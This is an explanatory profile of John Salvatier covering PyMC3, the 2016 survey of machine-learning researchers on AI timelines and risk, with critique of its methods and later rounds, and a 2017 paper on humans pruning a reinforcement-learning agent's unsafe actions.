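# John Salvatier: the 2016 survey of AI researchers, human-guided reinforcement learning, and an essay on detail

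## Who is John Salvatier, and how was the 2016 survey of AI researchers made?

John Salvatier is a programmer and researcher who has worked on statistical software and on forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence. He wrote much of PyMC3, a Python package for Bayesian statistics. In 2016 he and Katja Grace surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI, and 352 responded. The central question was when machines would outperform people at every task. He also co-wrote a 2017 paper on how a person can guide a learning agent, and wrote the essay "Reality has a surprising amount of detail".

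### From PyMC3 to AI Impacts

Salvatier came to AI forecasting from industry. According to PyData's *John Salvatier*, a speaker biography for a data-analysis conference, he worked at Amazon and had a background in finance, engineering and statistics. His talk was about PyMC3, of which he was the primary author.

PyMC3 is a tool for probabilistic programming, in which the user writes a statistical model as a short program and the computer does the inference. The user specifies which quantities are unknown, how plausible their possible values seemed before any data came in (the prior), and how the data would arise from them. The software then works out which values remain plausible given the data (the posterior). In *Probabilistic programming in Python using PyMC3* (2016), Salvatier, Thomas Wiecki and Chris Fonnesbeck give an example that models an outcome as a linear function of two predictors,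 with roughly one line of code for each line of the mathematics. They simulated 100 data points with a true intercept of 1, and PyMC3 estimated it at 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.46.

Most models have no formula for the posterior, so the software approximates it by drawing thousands of samples. Older samplers take random steps and become slow when a model has many unknowns. PyMC3's main sampler, the No-U-Turn Sampler, uses the gradient (the slope of the log posterior with respect to each unknown) to find regions of high probability. Deriving gradients by hand is laborious, so PyMC3 uses Theano, a library that computes them by automatic differentiation, which breaks the calculation into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each. Fonnesbeck reported in *The First Release of PyMC3* that models which had needed 50,000 to 100,000 iterations now typically needed 2,000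 to 3,000. Discrete unknowns, such as counts, have no gradient, so PyMC3 uses an older method for them.

Salvatier created the design that combined the sampler and Theano for Python users. He invented neither, and a rival package, Stan, already offered this kind of sampling. Fonnesbeck, who had started the PyMC project in 2003, described the release as the result of more than five years of collaborative work, but credited the redesign and rewrite primarily to Salvatier's "vision and work".

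In late 2015 Salvatier moved from Seattle to Berkeley to try out research at AI Impacts, a small group that studies the likely effects of human-level AI. Each of its posts collects the evidence on one question, such as how soon human-level AI might arrive or how much warning people would get, and the group plans to keep revising them as disagreements surface. Grace (2015), its co-founder, wrote that November that Salvatier was interviewing AI researchers with her, helping to design a new survey and evaluating avenues for research. The interviews were partly groundwork for the survey, but she mostly wanted long answers from a few people on questions where a survey collects one-word answers from everybody, some of whom may have misunderstood the question.

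Little of his other work at AI Impacts is publicly documented. Grace's update describes his part in the interviews and the research avenues in a single sentence, and the survey is the only substantial AI Impacts publication from that period that clearly carries his name. AI Impacts now lists him as a past contributor. He stayed involved with the survey and co-authored *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* with Grace, Sandkühler and others. The paper reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and gives his affiliation as "Independent".

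### Whom they asked

Grace and Salvatier ran the survey with Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, political scientists at Yale, and Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they tried to reach everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors and got 352 responses, a rate of 21%. The responses arrived between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

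Surveying everyone on a list of conference authors restricts the survey to machine learning, but it is a cleaner way to choose experts than the best-known earlier survey used, because the organisers have no discretion over who counts as one. For that earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people responded. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, where participants are mostly committed to building it. Only 29 responses came from the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

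People with strong views about AI might be more willing than others to fill in a survey about it. To limit this bias, the team left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation email, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, promised confidentiality and offered money. According to the closing page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, every tenth person would receive $250, an average of $25 each. However, the topic, progress in artificial intelligence, appeared on the first screen, so anyone who opened the link could still leave at that point.

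The full questionnaire was too long for twelve minutes, so each person saw only a random part of it. Each respondent estimated when AI would reach four of 32 milestones, which were specific tasks such as folding laundry as well as a clothing-store employee. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to achieve it and do so in under a year. Because the questions were split up this way, the results for some milestones rest on as few as 24 people. The central question, about machines that outperform people at everything, also went to only part of the sample. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, breaks down the answers to that question by region, and the regional groups add up to 211 people.

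### What they asked

The central question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom coined the term to avoid phrases like "artificial general intelligence" that respondents might link with a particular camp. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in.

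Salvatier and his colleagues kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, saying it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier definition had said "most" rather than "every" and "at least as well" rather than "better", and had not required machines to be cheaper. They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Because machines would meet the stricter definition later, the dates forecast in 2016 should, other things being equal, be later than those from 2012 and 2013 even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

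How a question is put can sway the answer, and the team therefore approached the date by three routes, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sets out:

- The direct route was to ask when HLMI would exist, on the assumption that human scientific activity continued without major disruption.
- A smaller group started from jobs. They dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go and dated that. Only then did they reach "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This version did not include the assumption about undisrupted science.
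- The indirect route, which the team took from the economist Robin Hanson, did not ask for a date at all. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Someone who has seen 20% of the distance covered in 10 years implies another 40 years at the same pace.

The third route assumes a constant rate of progress. It also gives a date for only a single subfield, such as computer vision, rather than for all human work.

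Questions in the first two routes were framed in two ways. Half the respondents were asked in how many years there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half were asked how likely the event was within 10 years, within 20, and so on (the fixed-years framing). The fixed-years half gave later dates, although a perfectly consistent person would draw the same curve of probability over time under either framing. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

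Both versions of the paper misstate the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50. The questionnaire used 10, 20 and 50 for the occupations and milestones, and 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. AI Impacts attributes the 40 to a typo for 50. The typo has little effect on the forecast, since 40 years is as good a point on a curve as 50, but it means the raw HLMI and occupation answers can't be compared at 50 years.

### From three answers to one curve

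Each respondent supplied three points: three years, each with a probability. To combine hundreds of such triples, Grace and colleagues first turned each one into a full curve showing, for every future year, the chance that the event has happened by then. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%, with one parameter for the shape and another for the time scale. For each person they picked the two values that made the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. Then they took the mean of all the curves, year by year:

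aggregate(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the event happening within t years. The headline date is the year this average reaches 50%.

That date is easy to misread, as an example with two people shows. Suppose Ann's median is 20 years, Bob's is 100, and both have exponential curves, which are gamma curves of shape 1. Ann's probability after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/20) and Bob's is 1 − 2^(−t/100). Their average reaches 50% when 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/100) = 1, at about 41 years. Ann's probability is then 75.5% and Bob's is 24.5%.

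The aggregate median of 41 years is neither person's median nor the midpoint between the two, which is 60 years. At 60 years, Ann's probability is 87.5% and Bob's is 34%, so the aggregate is already 61%. Ann's curve rises mostly in the early years, which pulls the aggregate median towards hers. Bob's curve rises more slowly and keeps the aggregate below 90% until about year 232, more than a century after Ann's probability reached nearly 100%.

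Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much these choices matter on the 2023 round, which used the same procedure. A curve with two parameters cannot in general pass through three points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent had given a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve had 99.98% there. Yet replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly hardly changed the aggregate. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it a good deal, lowering the probabilities for early years and raising them for late ones. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement, and there does not seem to be a right answer.

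A gamma curve also always approaches a probability of 100% over time, so the method can't represent the view that HLMI will never arrive. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey let respondents answer "never", and 28 of 170 did so when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely to exist.

### Did the respondents represent the field?

Four in five of the invited authors did not answer. To see whether they differed from those who did, the team looked up public information (university pages, LinkedIn, Google Scholar) on 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and 406 people they counted as respondents, although they report only 352 responses elsewhere in the paper. Grace and colleagues concluded that the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin were small, but their own figures are less reassuring.

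| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not differ. The geographic differences are not a concern. But respondents had about 40% fewer citations than non-respondents, had spent two and a half fewer years in the field, and included proportionally about half as many women. A few famous non-respondents do not explain the citation gap, because it is just as wide on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very highly cited researchers. Junior researchers were overrepresented in the survey, and "small" understates by how much.

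The better defence is that citations and seniority made little difference to the forecasts. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the respondents' HLMI dates and found that neither trait predicted them. The gaps in the table are each about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the regression, a full standard deviation of either trait went with a change of about 10% in the forecast, in opposite directions and well within the margin of error. By a rough calculation, even at the far edge of that margin, either gap would move the forecast by only about a tenth. Region was the trait that strongly predicted a person's dates, and the two groups matched on region.

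The regression cannot rule out that people who declined the survey think differently from people who accepted with the same citation count and years in the field. Salvatier and his co-authors acknowledge this, and claim to rule out a large bias only from the variables they measured. The most useful missing variable is interest in the subject. Among respondents, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, but nobody knows the figure for those who declined. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later defence of the whole survey series, Grace offers a partial check from 2023. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the full sample. This is reassuring about the 2023 risk questions but does not bear on the dates forecast in 2016.

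A second worry was that machine-learning authors might not represent AI researchers in general, so the team compared their results with another survey. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh questioned 200 authors from two broader AI conferences and 101 robotics experts early in 2017. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. The 2016 survey's comparable figure was 2057, the plain median under the fixed-probabilities framing. Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs and took the similar dates as a sign that their result held outside machine learning.

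The two surveys defined human-level AI differently. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which refers to "most human professions" and "a typical human". Salvatier and his colleagues had replaced that wording because they wanted something more demanding. Machines should be able to do most professions passably well before they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so Walsh's experts should have given earlier dates. Instead, they gave dates four to eight years later. Either they were more cautious about AI than the machine-learning authors, or respondents in both surveys answered a vaguer question about human-level AI and paid little attention to the definition they were given.

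## What did the survey find, and how have its forecasts held up?

In aggregate, the respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years of 2016 and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They gave full automation of labor a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. Grace and colleagues led the 2017 paper with these forecasts. The respondents also gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected machines to outdo truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053.

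Individual answers varied enormously, apparently without the respondents realising it. According to AI Impacts, more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. The clearest divide was between people who had taken their first degree in Asia, whose aggregate forecast was 30 years to HLMI, and those who had studied in North America, whose forecast was 74. The North American group still put HLMI nearly three times as far away when citations, seniority, gender and question framing were held constant. The two groups' forecasts differed by less than six months for truck drivers but by 64 years for full automation. They seem to have agreed about the near future and disagreed where there was little evidence. Grace and colleagues did not explain the gap.

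The respondents were hopeful but uneasy about the consequences of HLMI. Their median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good long-run outcome for humanity, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for one that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". They thought a sudden leap was unlikely, giving a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI.

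Almost half of the respondents (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. The survey also included a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective may pursue it to disastrous extremes. About 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. AI Impacts took the safety answers as "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That goes too far, because most respondents accepted the premise but did not think the work was urgent.

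### Why the wording moved the dates by decades

The respondents put HLMI 45 years away and full automation of labor 122 years away, a gap that is hard to defend. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any job, so every occupation is already automatable. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than HLMI.

The gap also appears in the plain medians, so averaging the curves did not create it. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 for full automation. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Within the jobs questions, the median 50% date for an occupation that respondents expected to be among the last automated was 100 years away, ten years later than the median for all occupations. Some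 respondents apparently gave a later date for the occupation they had just named than for all occupations, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That instruction can't explain much of the gap. When Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 round by the original method, the forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but only a 20% chance of full automation by 2051. Disruption alone would account for that difference only if respondents thought it at least 60% likely that some disaster would hold up AI within 28 years.

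The order of the questions is a more likely cause. People who answered the jobs version had just thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and then about an occupation they expected to be automated last. They therefore had a particular obstacle in mind when they were asked about full automation, whereas the phrase "every task" doesn't suggest one. This is a guess, since nobody has tested it separately.

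Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, or the reverse. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI at 40 years, while the second put the chance by then at only 30%.

The framing of the question made a large difference for the milestone of writing a good school essay. Respondents who named years put the 50% point at 7 years, or 2023, while those who named probabilities for fixed years gave a 25% chance by 2026 and 50% by 2036. Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's milestone forecasts, compared the two framings on ten milestones and found later dates under fixed years for only five, no difference for three and earlier dates for two.

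The 45-year headline figure depends on an editorial choice. It averages over the two ways of asking about probability but leaves out the version about full automation of jobs. If the team had led with full automation, newspapers would have reported 2138. For the 2023 round, Adamczewski gave the HLMI and full-automation versions equal weight and got a median of 2073, between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cite the 2023 results, seven gave a date for either event, and six of those gave only the earlier HLMI date.

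Grace and her co-authors have kept every framing in every round, and they count the effects of wording as evidence that even the aggregate answers are not an accurate guide. They defend the survey on the grounds that averages of many noisy guesses have worked well in other fields, and that AI researchers at least know the technology. In the FAQ from AI Impacts, Grace adds that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that a large group of fairly well-informed people will often guess better than whoever is making the decision. That is a good argument for running the survey, but a weaker one for quoting 2061 on its own.

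### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

If the respondents had been tracking something real, their dates should have moved as AI improved. For six years they hardly did.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (looser definition) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

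The figures for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. Their date of 2136 is two years earlier than the original estimate of 122 years implies. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a survey of authors from the same two conferences. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and their colleagues asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than every task, so the date should have been earlier, but it was almost the same. As with Walsh's survey, the respondents may not have paid much attention to the definition.

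Three years after the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked its respondents about HLMI again, using the original wording. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match, the aggregate forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift could easily be chance.

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held very similar views to the rest, so the new venues do not explain the change. Answers still depended on how the question was framed, with the fixed-years group in 2023 putting HLMI 34 years away and the fixed-probabilities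 group 17.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome halved, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while their median estimate for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. The share who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose from 49% (by the later paper's count) to 70%. Grace ran another round in 2024 but had not published its results when she wrote the FAQ in October 2025.

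### Scoring the milestones

It is too early to score the HLMI forecast. It gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that HLMI did not arrive is consistent with it. The milestone forecasts are a better test because many of their dates have passed.

Levermore judged that AI had publicly reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the respondents had expected about 9. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their median forecasts, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and its outcome, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The score would have been worse if the forecast dates had been 50% further away or a third closer. He concluded that the respondents had done fairly well.

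The score is less impressive than the total. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though that figure could only be chosen in hindsight. Levermore's method also rounded the forecasts down, which counts against the respondents. When he randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so they did know something about which tasks AI would master first.

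The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list in 2023 and at first found the accuracy "mind-boggling". Six milestones had come later than the median forecast and six earlier. He then graded the 2022 round, which put the same questions to mostly different people. By the time he wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than this group expected. The group predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, reached five of the nine milestones, which the group had expected to take between four and ten years.

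Alexander suspects that whatever year people are asked such questions, they give a number of years that sounds reasonable. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later, half the time that had passed. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because their stock answer of five to ten years for medium-hard tasks happened to fit the progress of the next few years.

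Evidence from after 2023 matters most for the mathematics forecasts. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the top human score was 90.

The table gives shortened versions of the conditions in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*. Each forecast is the year in which the 2016 survey's aggregate forecast reached a 50% probability.

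| Milestone | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best human players | 2019 | No system had done it by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen | 2022 | No system had done it by February 2023 | Levermore |
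| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2022 | No system had done it by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | AI did this in 2021 | Alexander |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | AI did this by 2023 | Alexander |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | AI did this by 2025 | DeepSeek |
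| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and generate the theorems too | 2059 | No system had done it by February 2023 | Levermore |

Several of these verdicts depend on the exact wording of the milestones. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top league in 2019, but it received data from the game's interface instead of video, and it did not beat the best players half the time. The survey was also about feasibility, so the absence of a system may only mean that the labs had lost interest. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, but the milestone only required a system to play well enough to win.

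Levermore and Alexander disagree about the essay milestone, which Levermore did not think AI had reached in February 2023. Alexander also called the forecast exactly right because he used the fixed-probabilities median of 2023. The published aggregate was 2026, and the fixed-years answers implied 2036.

The graders also disagreed about Atari games. Zhang and colleagues counted that milestone as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark, but neither Levermore nor Alexander did. The forecast date is also uncertain. The original paper's method gives a 50% date of about 2025, but Zhang and colleagues combined the same kind of curves differently and got late 2033.

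The assessment of research mathematics was made well before the Putnam result, so it doesn't show what AI can do now. The Putnam result doesn't show whether AI has reached the milestone either, because the contest's questions have known solutions, while the milestone requires AI to devise and prove its own theorems. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents still expected this to come late, about 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel.

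The respondents were too optimistic about games and robots, and too pessimistic about language, code and especially competition mathematics.

### Reception and criticism

Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research, ranked the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues 16th on its list of that year's most discussed research articles. The BBC, *Newsweek*, *New Scientist* and *The Economist* covered it. According to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, journalists tended to highlight the gap between Asia and North America and the 5% chance of catastrophe, which they usually described as low. Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, welcomed the survey as a good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field, though six years later he found much to doubt in its forecasts.

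Much of the later argument has been about the 5%. One objection is that people unused to small probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found that members of the public gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be strange if they all meant something tiny. These points answer the objection well, but they do less to address the worry that many respondents have no settled number in mind. There is some reason to suspect this, because the wording of the questions affected the dates respondents gave.

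Grace acknowledges that it is unclear what respondents were picturing. The 2016 question gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and in later rounds some respondents wrote in other catastrophes. The 2016 answers therefore don't support the claim of "a 5% chance of extinction." According to the FAQ, the median has been at least 5% in every round Grace has run, but when Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, the median for the worst one was 2%.

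## How can a person guide a learning agent without knowing how it learns?

While at AI Impacts, Salvatier also worked on the machine learning problem of how to train a program by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a person to steer such a program without knowing anything about its algorithm. David Abel of Brown University was the first author, and Salvatier's other co-authors were Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford and Owain Evans, who also worked on the 2016 survey. The paper does not specify what each of the four contributed.

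### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions, including disastrous ones, to find out.

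The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

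V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally from there. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, even if a is not the best choice, and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knew Q\* could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate these values from experience. Others adjust the policy directly, or learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Researchers tend to try several algorithms on a hard problem, and a scheme for human advice that depends on how one algorithm works needs substantial rewriting for the next. Abel and his co-authors wanted a scheme that would work with all of these algorithms.

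### A program between the agent and its environment

"Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning" treats the agent as a function L, which takes a state and a reward and returns an action. The agent may have a memory and may act randomly. The human is another function, H, which takes in information and returns advice, both in whatever form suits the task. A protocol program P connects them. Like L, P takes a state and a reward and returns an action, so it can stand in for the agent. Before returning an action, it can call L and H as often as necessary.

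The scheme is agent-agnostic because the person never touches the agent's code and can change only the actions that P passes to the environment and the states and rewards that P passes to the agent. Abel and colleagues show that several familiar training methods are protocol programs of this kind.

In reward shaping, P passes the reward to the person, who adjusts it before the agent receives it. One well-known version adds a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, where φ scores how promising a state looks. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel out except for −φ of the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so the bonuses can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

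To train the agent in simulation, P connects it to a simulator while the person watches. Once the person declares the agent ready, P switches to passing it real states and rewards. State manipulation changes what the agent observes. For example, the person might replace the raw state with a few useful high-level features. By the time the person stops supplying these features, the agent may have learned to work them out for itself.

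The paper acknowledges that this generality has drawbacks. The agent can't query the person when an answer would be most useful, and the person can't fit the advice to what the agent has already learned.

### Blocking a move into lava

Most of the paper is about action pruning, which means blocking certain actions so that they are never carried out. The paper's example is an agent that moves around a grid one square at a time. The goal gives a reward of +1, squares of lava give −200, and all other squares give 0.

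A person checks each move. The agent starts in column 3, row 4, and moves down, which is safe, so the person lets the move through. From column 3, row 3, it then tries to move right, into lava. P sends no action to the environment. Instead, it returns the same square to the agent as its next state, with a reward of −200 or lower, the same sort of penalty the agent would receive for entering the lava.

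To the agent, moving right from that square appears to leave it in place and bring a large penalty, and nothing in its data shows that a person stepped in. An agent that learns from rewards will therefore try the move less often. P makes the agent choose again until it picks a permitted action, so an agent that ignored the penalty and never varied its choice would be stuck there. The penalty must also be big enough, because in a task where every ordinary move brings a negative reward, a small penalty would make the blocked action preferable to moving.

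P also stores the blocked combination of state and action and blocks it automatically from then on. In a small grid, the person can stop watching once the agent has tried every deadly move once.

### How accurate does the person have to be?

A person can easily recognise lava, but in most tasks they have only a rough idea of how good each action is and might block the best one by mistake. The paper therefore gives a rule for a person whose estimated Q-values, Q_H, are never off by more than β. In each state, the person keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate and prunes the rest.

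Suppose that β is 1 and that a state offers three actions:

| Action | True value | Person's estimate | Kept? | Loss from taking it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 6.5 | 7.5 | Yes | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | No | 5 |

The highest estimate is 9, so the rule keeps everything estimated at 7 or more. It prunes C but keeps B, because the person has underrated A and overrated B.

The rule always keeps the best action. That action's estimate is at most β below its true value. Any other action's estimate is at most β above its own true value, which is no higher than the best action's. The best action's estimate can therefore be at most 2β below the highest estimate, and 2β is the largest gap the rule allows.

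A similar argument limits the damage from a kept action k. If a\* is the best action and M is the highest estimate in that state, then

Q\*(k) ≥ Q_H(k) − β ≥ M − 3β ≥ Q_H(a\*) − 3β ≥ Q\*(a\*) − 4β

Each step uses either the person's accuracy or the pruning rule. So with β = 1, no kept action can be more than 4 below the best, and B's loss of 3.5 is close to the worst case.

The rule is better at preventing catastrophes than at choosing between similar actions. If reaching the goal ends the run, every safe move in the lava grid is worth between 0 and 1, while a move into lava is worth −199 at most. A person whose estimates were off by as much as 49 would still block every move into lava, but couldn't help the agent find the shortest route. The person also has to know roughly how wrong their estimates are, because the rule may prune the best action if they set β too low.

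### The bound covers one mistake, not a whole policy

The paper states its guarantee more strongly than this. Its Equation 4 says that the value of the agent's policy is never more than 4β below the optimum:

V^L(s) ≥ V\*(s) − 4β

The proof does not establish that, because it compares Q\*-values. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and acting optimally from then on, but an agent that is still learning may make the same mistake at every step.

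A counterexample, which is not in the paper, has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The good action gives a reward of 4 and the bad one gives 0. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the good action is worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40. Choosing the bad action once and the good one from then on is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. A person with β = 1 might estimate these values at 39 and 37, so the rule keeps both actions. Equation 4 then implies that any policy the agent follows is worth at least 36. But an agent that always chooses the bad action earns 0, so it loses 40 rather than the maximum of 4 that the equation implies.

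The right bound for a whole policy follows from adding up the losses. Each mistake costs at most 4β, and a mistake t steps from now counts for γ^t of that, so the total is at most

4β(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 4β/(1 − γ)

In the example this is exactly 40. With γ = 0.99 it would be 400β, a hundred times the published figure. Reinforcement learning researchers have long known that errors build up in this way. Singh and Yee proved in 1994 that an agent that acts on state values with errors of up to ε can lose as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

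The slip does not undermine the method, because the best action is always available and an agent that learns well will eventually choose it. But while the agent is still learning, when a person's help matters most, pruning provides a much weaker guarantee than the one in Equation 4.

### Two experiments without a live human

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two simple environments. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which the agent controls a paddle. Catcher has no catastrophes, so they added one, a large negative reward whenever the paddle went over a speed limit. The agent used an off-the-shelf version of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that improves the agent's policy directly in small steps. They ran 16 trials of 400,000 actions.

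By the end, the unassisted agent had learned to avoid speeding and scored nearly as well as the one with pruning, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. That gap was almost guaranteed, since only the unassisted agent could receive the heavy penalty for speeding. The more useful finding was that pruning did not visibly harm learning, even though the assisted agent repeatedly took actions that left it where it was.

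The second experiment was meant to speed up learning rather than prevent disasters. In the Taxi task, a taxi on a 10×10 grid must pick up a passenger and drop them at their destination. The protocol program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger elsewhere and gave the agent a penalty of only 0.01. By a rough count, this cuts the combinations of taxi and passenger positions from 10,000 to 200, because the passenger can no longer be left on an arbitrary square.

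Pruning clearly helped Q-learning, and it helped R-MAX even more. R-MAX treats anything it has not tried as highly rewarding, so it explores thoroughly. With pruning, it effectively solved the task after a few episodes.

The method worked unchanged with TRPO, Q-learning and R-MAX, which learn in very different ways, and that is fair support for calling it agent-agnostic. The experiments provide much less evidence about the human part of the scheme, because both used a program written in advance, rather than a live human, to decide what to block. The team explained that using a real person would have taken a huge amount of work and slowed training.

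They also listed three difficulties for larger environments, where no table could hold every dangerous combination of state and action. A classifier would instead have to learn from the person's decisions and then take over.

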